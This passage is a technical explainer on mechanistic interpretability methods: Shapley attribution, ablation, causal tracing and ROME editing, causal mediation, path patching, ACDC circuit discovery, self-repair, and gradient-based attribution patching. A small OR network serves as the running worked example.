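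For the OR network on (1, 1), let V be y and switch neurons off by setting them to zero. Switching on h1 raises y from 0 to 1 if h2 is off, but adds nothing if h2 is already on. Each neuron's average contribution is therefore ½, whereas single ablations gave both 0.

These scores of ½ depend on which parts of the network count as components and what values replace their outputs. If g counts as a component too, h1 and h2 get ⅔ each and g gets −⅓, although the network is the same. Ghorbani and Zou replace the output of a filter in an image network with its mean. In the OR network, holding both h1 and h2 at their mean of 0.5 still gives y = 1 on (1, 1), so both neurons would get a score of 0.

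Exact Shapley values are out of reach for large networks, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate them in three ways:

- They sample random orders of removal instead of trying every order.
- They stop following an order once accuracy falls below a threshold, and count the remaining contributions as zero.
- They concentrate further samples on filters that might or might not belong in the top 100, which cut the number of samples about elevenfold in one test.

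Even so, scoring the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. The reported total is about 45 million forward passes, each on a batch of 128 images, but the reported 3,000 sampled orders, most with fewer than 1,500 removals, would give about 4.5 million. Because removing about 10% of the filters at random breaks Inception-v3, early stopping also means that the scores mostly reflect what a filter contributes while nearly all the others still work.

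Removing the 10 filters with the highest scores lowered accuracy on held-out images from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. In a second network, which classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a test set balanced by race and gender. Accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining.

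These tests resemble the procedure that produced the scores, which also removed filters and measured accuracy. They are good evidence that the estimates are accurate enough to be useful, but they don't show what the filters compute.

### Activations the network never produces

The objection to unrealistic inputs also applies inside a network, because an intervention may give later layers activations unlike those they received in training. *reward-lens* describes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning as an activation.

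Taking replacements from real inputs does not remove the problem. In the OR network, copying g from (0, 0) into (1, 1) gives y = 2, and copying it from (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives y = −1. Both values of g occur normally, but never with these values of h1 and h2, and the network never produces either output without intervention.

Zhang and Nanda found signs of this problem in GPT-2 small. They corrupted IOI sentences either by adding random noise to the vector for a name or by swapping the name for the other one in the sentence. One early attention head normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred twice. With noise, the head appeared to harm performance instead, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Swapping the name did not cause this reversal. They call this evidence tentative, but it supports their advice to use source and base inputs that are both natural.

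Li and Janson reply that a strict ban on unusual states would rule out almost every internal intervention. One can nearly always work out a neuron's value from the others in its layer, so changing any one of them creates a combination the network would not produce. They argue that an intervention does harm when it gives later layers false information. This can happen even with a normal activation if it belongs to the wrong input, whereas an unusual state is harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to the original.

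Another remedy is to train the network with random components switched off, a technique called dropout, so that it learns to treat zero as missing information. However, this produces a different network from the one that needed explaining. It also encourages redundancy, which makes it harder to trace a behaviour to a few components.

The objection is weaker when the intervention produces a specific, interpretable change, which is hard to dismiss as an accident of an unusual state. In the OR network, for example, the result y = 2 correctly shows that g subtracts 1 when both inputs are on. A general drop in accuracy is much weaker evidence, because almost any disturbance could have caused it.

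### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where a language model recalls facts. They worked with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, and 1,000 prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). Each trace compares three runs:

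- a normal run;
- a corrupted run, with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("Space Needle");
- a run with the same noise in which one internal activation is restored to its normal value.

This tests sufficiency because the noisy prompt is the base and the normal prompt is the source. The noise, which had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

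Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject helped most at layer 15, where it raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoration in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt.

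The MLP figure comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's MLP had a negligible effect. The trace therefore identifies a broad band of layers. Individual traces also vary considerably from the average. When the model recalled the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive activations were at "Mitsubishi", not at "Electric", the last word of the name. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many traces do not show the proposed division between MLPs and attention.

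The type of corruption also affects the results. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns with other kinds of noise, provided it was strong enough. But when Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower, the peak in the middle layers nearly vanished. The peak with noise was two to five times as high as with the swap. They do not conclude that the original results were an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak.

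Li and Janson repeated the tracing with an optimised constant in place of the subject's vectors. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. Restoring groups of attention layers centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The constant was trained to maximise recovery for whichever component they restored, which partly explains the higher peak. The low scores for the middle attention layers are more persuasive, because the same training did not raise them.

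### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues checked their hypothesis by changing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a memory that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. They compute a key k* for the subject and find a value v* that makes the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. They then replace W with

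W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C records how keys vary in ordinary text and Λ is proportional to the error v* − Wk*. The new matrix returns v* for k* and disturbs other stored pairs as little as possible. Averaged over many facts, edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of the traces.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared traces and edits one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability the trace restored and how much a ROME edit raised the probability of a new, false answer.

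Traced effects were a poor guide to which layer to edit. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between traced effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the traced effect raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect may explain part of this result, but it cannot explain all of it. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average over 96% of the possible improvement, leaving little variation for a trace to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for the traces to explain, but they never added more than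 3.2 percentage points.

The OR network shows that a correct trace can still be a poor guide to editing. Take (0, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. Restoring h1 brings y back to 1, while restoring g does nothing because g is 0 on both inputs, so the trace correctly assigns the whole effect to h1. Suppose we want y to be 0 on (1, 0) and unchanged on the other three inputs. Although g has no traced effect, changing its equation to g = ReLU(h1) achieves this exactly, since y then equals h2.

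Hase and colleagues likewise conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. A trace identifies activations that carry the information needed for the answer, while an edit succeeds wherever a change in the weights can override that information. The low correlation therefore does not refute the traces, but it does undermine a common way of confirming them, because a successful edit at the traced layer is weak evidence for the trace if edits at other layers also succeed. It also means that anyone correcting a model should compare edits at different layers directly. Averaged traces were still somewhat useful because they pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average.

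Successful edits seem to change an association between particular words rather than what the model treats as a fact. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that an edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* found that, in GPT-2 XL and a later model, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, ROME scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited statement.

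## Following an effect along paths through the network

On the input (1, 1), zeroing h1 in the OR network leaves y at 1, so a single ablation gives h1 a score of 0. But h1 has two effects on y that cancel out. It adds 1 directly, and it also switches on g, which subtracts 1. To measure the two effects separately, an experimenter has to control which paths a change can take through the network.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

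McGrath and colleagues define three effects of changing a component Z from its normal value z to a new value z′ while the input stays the same. Let Y be the output metric and M the components between Z and the output. Changing Z moves M from its normal values m to new values m′.

- Total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y
- Direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y
- Indirect effect = Y(do(Z = z, M = m′)) − Y

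The total effect lets the change spread everywhere. The direct effect keeps M at its normal values, so the change can only reach the output without passing through M. The indirect effect puts Z back to normal and keeps only the changes in M. For h1 in the OR network, M contains only g, and four runs on (1, 1) give all three effects (h2 is 1 throughout):

| Run | h1 | g | y | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
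| 1. Normal run | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2. Set h1 to 0 and recompute g | 0 | 0 | 1 | Total: 0 |
| 3. Set h1 to 0 and hold g at its value from run 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Direct: −1 |
| 4. Leave h1 alone and set g to its value from run 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Indirect: +1 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because y is the sum of h1, h2 and −g, but this does not hold in general. If the metric only records whether y is at least 1, the direct effect is still −1, but the indirect effect is 0 because raising y from 1 to 2 doesn't change the metric. The two effects then sum to −1, while the total effect is 0.

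Direct effects on the logits take little computation in a transformer, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. One can subtract a layer's normal output from its replacement output and multiply the result by the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. McGrath and colleagues show that this gives the exact direct effect if the last normalisation step, which rescales the stream, keeps the scale it had in the normal run. Only components at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next word, because anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head first.

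### Gender bias in GPT-2

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences use causal mediation analysis to separate direct from indirect effects. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches then affects the disease too. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first large-scale use of this analysis inside a language model. It treated the model's neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin in the drug example.

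One measure of gender bias in GPT-2 is the probability of the less stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the more stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of the replacement is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The indirect effect through a neuron is the proportional change when "nurse" stays in place but the neuron is set to the value it takes when the word is "man". The direct effect is the proportional change when the word is replaced but the neuron is held at its "nurse" value.

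Vig and colleagues measure the indirect effect in this study with the same experiment as activation patching. They treat the change of word as the cause and the neuron as the mediator. McGrath and colleagues would call the same quantity the neuron's total effect, because they treat the component itself, here the neuron, as the cause and later components as the mediators.

The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, intervening on about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and more than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. In separate tests with sentences about two people, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. Vig and colleagues picked the 10 by repeatedly adding the head that increased the effect most, and many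 of the other 134 heads reduced it.

The effects of single neurons predicted their joint effect poorly. In GPT-2 small, they added up to 4.0, whereas intervening on all the neurons at once gave 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but a metric based on ratios produces some of it automatically. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects of 0.6 add up to 6, while their joint effect is 1.6¹⁰ − 1, or about 109. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under other metrics, including a logarithmic one, so the choice of metric probably does not explain the whole gap. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%.

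### Path patching

An indirect effect combines every route that passes through the mediators. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. To measure how much a sender (one attention head) matters through its influence on a receiver (a later head, or the logits), they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the base input and on the source input, and record all activations.
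2. Run the base input again with the sender set to its source value and every other head held at its base value. Record the value that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the base input a last time, with the receiver set to the recorded value and everything after it recomputed.
4. Compare the output metric with its value in the normal run.

This takes four forward passes. Step 2 recomputes the MLPs, so a "direct" path between two heads may run through MLPs but not through a third head. In the OR network, with (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, patching the connection from h1 to g raises y to 2, and patching the connection from h1 to y lowers it to 0. These are the indirect and direct effects from the table. In a larger network, where a component has many outgoing connections, path patching measures the effect of each one separately.

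### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56. To make the source inputs, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name.

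They worked backwards from the output. Patching the connection from each head to the logits picked out three heads that raised the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", and two that lowered it. They named the three *name movers*, because these heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. Next they patched connections into the name movers and found four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". Connections into those four led to heads that detect the repeated name. The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

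| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Give a similar signal, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject, "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
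| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads might pass information to other heads about which name to avoid or which position to avoid. The two signals can be separated by using source sentences that reverse only one of them. Reversing the position signal changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Reversing the name signal only lowered it to 1.77. The information these heads pass on is therefore mostly about position in the sentence.

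If the model depends on detecting repetition, repeating the right name should make it prefer the wrong one more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra mention of the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence because they used the circuit to predict a failure on sentences unlike those used to find it, although they concede that someone could have found such examples without it.

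The circuit alone keeps 87% of the logit difference, but a search for gaps found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The explanation also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first does little harm, but the model can't do the task when all of these are removed.

Researchers still use the task as a testbed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of its prompts right, presumably under a stricter rule in which the correct name must beat every other word. The circuit is also now too famous to be a fair test of whether an AI agent can discover one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 recites its main parts when asked, while wrongly crediting the work to Anthropic. (Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.)

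### Automated circuit discovery

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. The user chooses a set of base and source inputs, a level of detail (such as heads and MLPs) and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works from the output back to the input:

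1. Take a component and one of the connections into it.
2. Replace what that connection carries with its value on the source input, and run the model. Connections removed earlier stay replaced.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
4. If the removal increases this distance by less than τ, leave the connection out permanently. Otherwise restore it.
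5. Repeat for every connection into the component, then move to the next component back.

When the task was to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, one run took 8 minutes on a single graphics processor and kept nine heads, all in the known circuit. That run used 50 sentences from one template and a coarse division of the network. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took hours.

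The nine heads did not include the negative name movers. ACDC removes whatever it can while staying close to the original output, so it tends to miss components that work against the answer. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found them but also kept many heads outside the known circuit.

Redundancy causes a different error, as the OR network shows. Take (1, 1) as the base, (0, 0) as the source and the change in y as the distance. Cutting any one connection among h1, h2, g and y changes y by 1, so ACDC keeps them all. But cutting the connection from x1 to h1 changes nothing, because g falls along with h1, so ACDC removes it. Now y depends entirely on x2, so the connection from x2 to h2 stays. The resulting circuit uses only x2, although the network uses both inputs. Testing the inputs in the opposite order would leave only x1. Conmy and colleagues found the same error in a small transformer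 they built to contain an OR.

They also found that ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. They scored how well it separated connections in the known circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the indirect-object task, it scored 0.87 with the KL divergence but 0.59 with the logit difference. The people who found the known circuit may have missed connections, so it is not a reliable standard. But the correct circuits are known for certain in two tiny transformers compiled from written programs. ACDC recovered both perfectly when it replaced activations with zero, but scored only 0.68 and 0.20 when it replaced them with activations from source inputs.

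Later methods mainly improved speed. Syed, Rager and Conmy used gradients to estimate the effect of all connections instead of testing each in turn. Conmy and colleagues report that this follow-up work was very effective, though no better at finding both inputs to an OR gate.

### Paths between neurons in image classifiers

Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, trace paths through image classifiers by intervening on the weights between layers. They start from a class, such as the digit 3, and zero the weights connecting one neuron in the last hidden layer to that class. In convolutional layers, they use whole filters instead of neurons. They then measure how the class's score changes across many images and test, at the 5% level, whether the average change differs from zero.

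A neuron is called critical if cutting its connections lowers the score, and harmful if cutting them raises it. The method then moves back one layer and, for each neuron there, cuts only its connections to the critical neurons already found. It repeats this until it reaches the input. The weights are restored after each test, and zeroing them has the same effect as zero ablation restricted to certain paths.

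The test shows only whether an average effect exists. With enough images, even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant, and effects of opposite sign can cancel, as they can in averages over inputs. The selection was stable when the researchers weakened the connections by varying amounts instead of cutting them, and 98 to 100% of the selected neurons appeared in every run.

Ahmad and colleagues turned the critical neurons' responses into maps of the important parts of an image, and compared these with standard attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. When they added noise to the image, their own maps changed least. This stability comes partly from the method's design, which fixes the set of critical neurons for each class before the comparison, whereas a gradient depends on the particular image.

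The comparison also tested faithfulness by covering the regions each map marks as important and measuring how much the class's probability fell. On small images, the causal maps did better than most methods but no better than excitation backpropagation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all the methods performed similarly. There is therefore evidence that the causal maps are more stable, but little evidence that they are more faithful.

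The list of harmful neurons could be used to repair a network without retraining it. Ahmad and colleagues blocked these neurons, or their connections to critical ones, while the network ran. They tested this on a digit classifier and on four ImageNet networks with ten animal classes, and report that blocking improved recognition of the chosen class and corrected some mistakes. They show the results as curves and give no accuracy figures in the text. Blocking takes much less computation than retraining, but a neuron that harms one class may help another, so anyone using the method should also check the other classes.

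The label "harmful" can also be misleading. On the input (1, 1), cutting g raises y from 1 to 2, so g counts as harmful by this criterion, even though it is the neuron that keeps the output correct.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun to copy the right name. The negative name movers had become less negative, and one even had a positive effect. The researchers suggested that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts.

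McGrath and colleagues tested this explanation on a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer before and after each replacement. The compensation is the sum of the changes in the later layers' direct effects.

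For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect, which is the loss of the layer's own contribution. Later layers therefore offset part of that loss rather than adding to it. A later attention layer typically increased its contribution, a response known as the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less.

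In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation also increased with the size of the loss, and at layer 23 of 32 a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

The OR network shows the second response in full, since g stops subtracting 1 when h1 is off. No backup neuron takes over from h1. A true backup could also produce a total effect of zero, but the direct effects before and after the ablation distinguish the two cases.

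Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes overcompensated for the missing head. Part of it came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head's output can shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

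### Whether a compensated component is a cause

Given self-repair, McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that had the effect in the intact network or the layers that compensate once it is removed. In the intact model, the name movers contribute more to the right name than any other heads do, yet removing them reduces the logit difference by only 5%. If causing an output meant being necessary for it, the name movers would barely matter. Judging components this way would also tend to dismiss important ones, if these have the best backups.

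Direct effects capture the importance of the name mover heads, but understate the importance of the S-inhibition heads, which affect the output almost entirely through other heads. A direct effect can also overstate a layer's importance, because a late MLP may undo part of what the layer adds.

McGrath and colleagues suggest using the theory of actual causality, from which Strobel and colleagues took the definition they applied to inputs. On the input (1, 1), holding g at its actual value of 1 and setting h1 to 0 changes y from 1 to 0, so h1 is an actual cause of the output even though its total effect is zero. The name movers are also actual causes, because patching the path from a name mover to the logits sharply lowers the logit difference when the other heads are held at their normal activations.

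This answer depends on which variables the causal model includes. Neither x1 nor x2 alone caused y = 1 on (1, 1) when the model contained only inputs and output, but each does once the model also contains g. In the other network for the same task, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the hidden neuron is 0 on (1, 1) and stays at 0 if x1 is switched off, so x1 alone is still not a cause. It is reasonable for the results to differ, since the two networks compute the same answers by different means. The drawback is that the test relies on a state the OR network never reaches by itself, with g on and h1 off.

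Wang and colleagues instead included the eight backup heads in the circuit, because they wanted an explanation that would still hold after parts of the model were removed. Shapley values would also give the backup heads some credit, since they average over cases in which the name movers are off. Both approaches describe how the network could behave with parts removed as well as how it behaved intact.

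Holding the backup heads at their normal values is the better test for explaining a single output of an unaltered network, because their response to an ablation played no part in producing that output. Removing a behaviour requires disabling the backups as well as the name movers, since disabling the name movers alone leaves 95% of the logit difference in place.

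## Estimating many effects at once with gradients

Exact patching takes one run of the network for every component on every prompt. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*), so patching each one separately is impractical. *Attribution patching* instead estimates all the effects from three passes through the network.

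Let a be a component's activation on the base input and a′ its activation on the source input. Let m(v) be the output metric when the component is set to v and the network recomputes everything downstream. Activation patching measures m(a′) − m(a). Attribution patching treats m as a straight line with the slope it has at a, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

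If the activation is a vector, the dot stands for a dot product. The three passes supply these numbers for every component:

1. A forward pass on the source input records every a′.
2. A forward pass on the base input records every a and the output metric.
3. A backward pass computes the gradients. It starts at the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer, so on its way to the input it produces the gradient for every activation.

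Estimating each component's effect then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) implements in a single line of code. The method requires a little more computation than one training step on one example, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Neel Nanda proposed it for language models, but engineers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune.

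### Where a straight line fails

In the OR network, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Patching h1 from 0 to 1 also raises g from 0 to 1, so y stays at 1 and the true effect is 0. But on the base input, g is at its kink, because h1 + h2 − 1 = 0. If we take the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, as software usually does, no gradient flows through g, so ∂y/∂h1 = 1 and the estimated effect is (1 − 0) × 1 = +1.

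The failure does not depend on that convention. If x2 were 0.9 on both inputs, g would be off on the base input and the estimate would still be +1, but the true effect would be only +0.1. The estimate can also be too low. If g is the output metric and the two inputs are the original ones, the patch raises the metric from 0 to 1, but the estimate is 0.

Averaging the gradient as h1 goes from 0 to 1 gives the right answer. Once h1 is above 0, g rises as fast as h1, so the gradient of y stays at 0 and the average is 0. This is Integrated Gradients applied to an activation instead of an input. With a finite number of points, the result can be slightly off. For example, five evenly spaced points that include the starting value give (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.2.

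A second-derivative correction does not help. It is zero in a ReLU network, as in the estimates of average causal effects, so the estimate remains +1.

### Scoring connections

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to connections, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). A connection's score is the change in the sender's output between the two inputs, multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input. The same three passes provide both factors. The experimenter then ranks the connections by absolute score and keeps the top k as the circuit.

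On three tasks with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, EAP recovered the known connections better on average than ACDC, which tests connections by exact patching. Its scores were still inaccurate. In a small transformer that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large. EAP can find circuits despite these errors because finding a circuit only requires the important connections to rank near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest. This combination did better than EAP alone.

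EAP does not work with KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommended for ACDC. On the unaltered base input, the divergence from the normal output is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solve this by averaging gradients over blends of the two inputs. For a connection from u to v, their score (EAP-IG) is

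(z′_u − z_u) · (1/K) Σ_k ∂m/∂z_v, evaluated at e′ + (k/K)(e − e′), for k = 1, ..., K

where z_u and z′_u are the sender's outputs on the base and source inputs, z_v is the receiver's input, and e and e′ are the vectors that represent the tokens of the two inputs. Five steps were enough in practice. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP. Circuits chosen by exact patching scores were sometimes better still.

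EAP-IG changes the whole input, so all the activations change together and a component's score does not estimate the effect of patching that component alone. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses a variant for learned features that averages gradients over intermediate values of the feature's own activation. When only one component changes, the estimate approaches the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. But for the 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps per head take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, while exact patching takes about 1,024 forward passes.

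### Missed components and AtP*

An experimenter can catch false positives by patching the highest-scoring components exactly. False negatives are harder to catch because nobody will check the low-scoring components. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives and corrected for them in a method called AtP*.

One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the first scores 6 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Replacing its key so that it scores 6 points lower cuts the weight to 0.002. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.03. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key,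 and uses gradients only for the computation after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, its total effect is 1. Overstating the indirect effect by just a tenth gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which hides most of the total. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect exposes the direct one.

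The researchers tested this on Pythia, a family of open research models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. In the largest model, the attention correction removed many of the misses among queries and keys. On a prompt about cities and countries, the repeated backward passes improved the estimates for three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two of these had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as the cancellation account predicts. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the underestimate, it must have been between indirect paths. The benefit shrank when they averaged over many prompts, since the cancellation tended to depend on the particular prompt.

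To bound the size of any effects AtP* may have missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components outside the top group. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives the smallest θ for which they can say, with, say, 99% confidence, that no remaining component has an effect larger than θ.

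The bound assumes that effects are roughly additive. In the OR network with (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, h1 and h2 affect the output only when both are patched. If each subset includes each neuron with probability p, the comparison gives h1 an effect of −p instead of 0. Small subsets keep this kind of bias low but require more samples.

### The size of the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the terms that the straight line leaves out. Let δ = a′ − a, and let H be the Hessian of the metric with respect to the component's activation. Then

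true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The remainder satisfies |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is an upper bound on how quickly the curvature changes between a and a′. This requires the metric to be smooth, which it is with the smooth activation functions in most current language models but not with ReLU.

H describes how the whole network after the component responds to a change. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is a very poor substitute, though it takes less compute. Across three model families, the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (correlation 0.04). Corrections based on local curvature produced errors above 750%.

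Zhang and Wang instead add the full term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. They get Hδ without computing H itself. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the dot product of the gradient and δ. This correction can overshoot if δ is large, so they also split the change into K equal steps and correct each one, which divides the bound on the error by K². In the OR network, five steps give an estimate of 0.2. The improvement comes entirely from taking the gradient at five points, because the curvature terms are still zero.

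Across attention heads in four models, the one-step correction reduced the relative error by 72 to 90%. In GPT-2 small, the median error fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. The results varied more for the five heads with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error on these heads as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
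|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

In the last row, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall with Pythia-410M, averaging the gradient over ten points for each head separately left an error of 63.9%, almost the same as the five-step correction. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, so the large error they share probably has some source other than curvature, and the analysis doesn't explain it.

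A *reliability score*, |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|), compares the correction with the estimate. In GPT-2 small, one head in the indirect-object circuit has the seventh-largest true effect (0.765), but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its score was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3 for flagging an estimate, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of flagged components were false alarms.

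Zhang and Wang propose saving time by correcting only the components that the score flags. But computing the score already gives the one-step correction, because both use the same Hessian product. The score is more useful for deciding which components to patch exactly.

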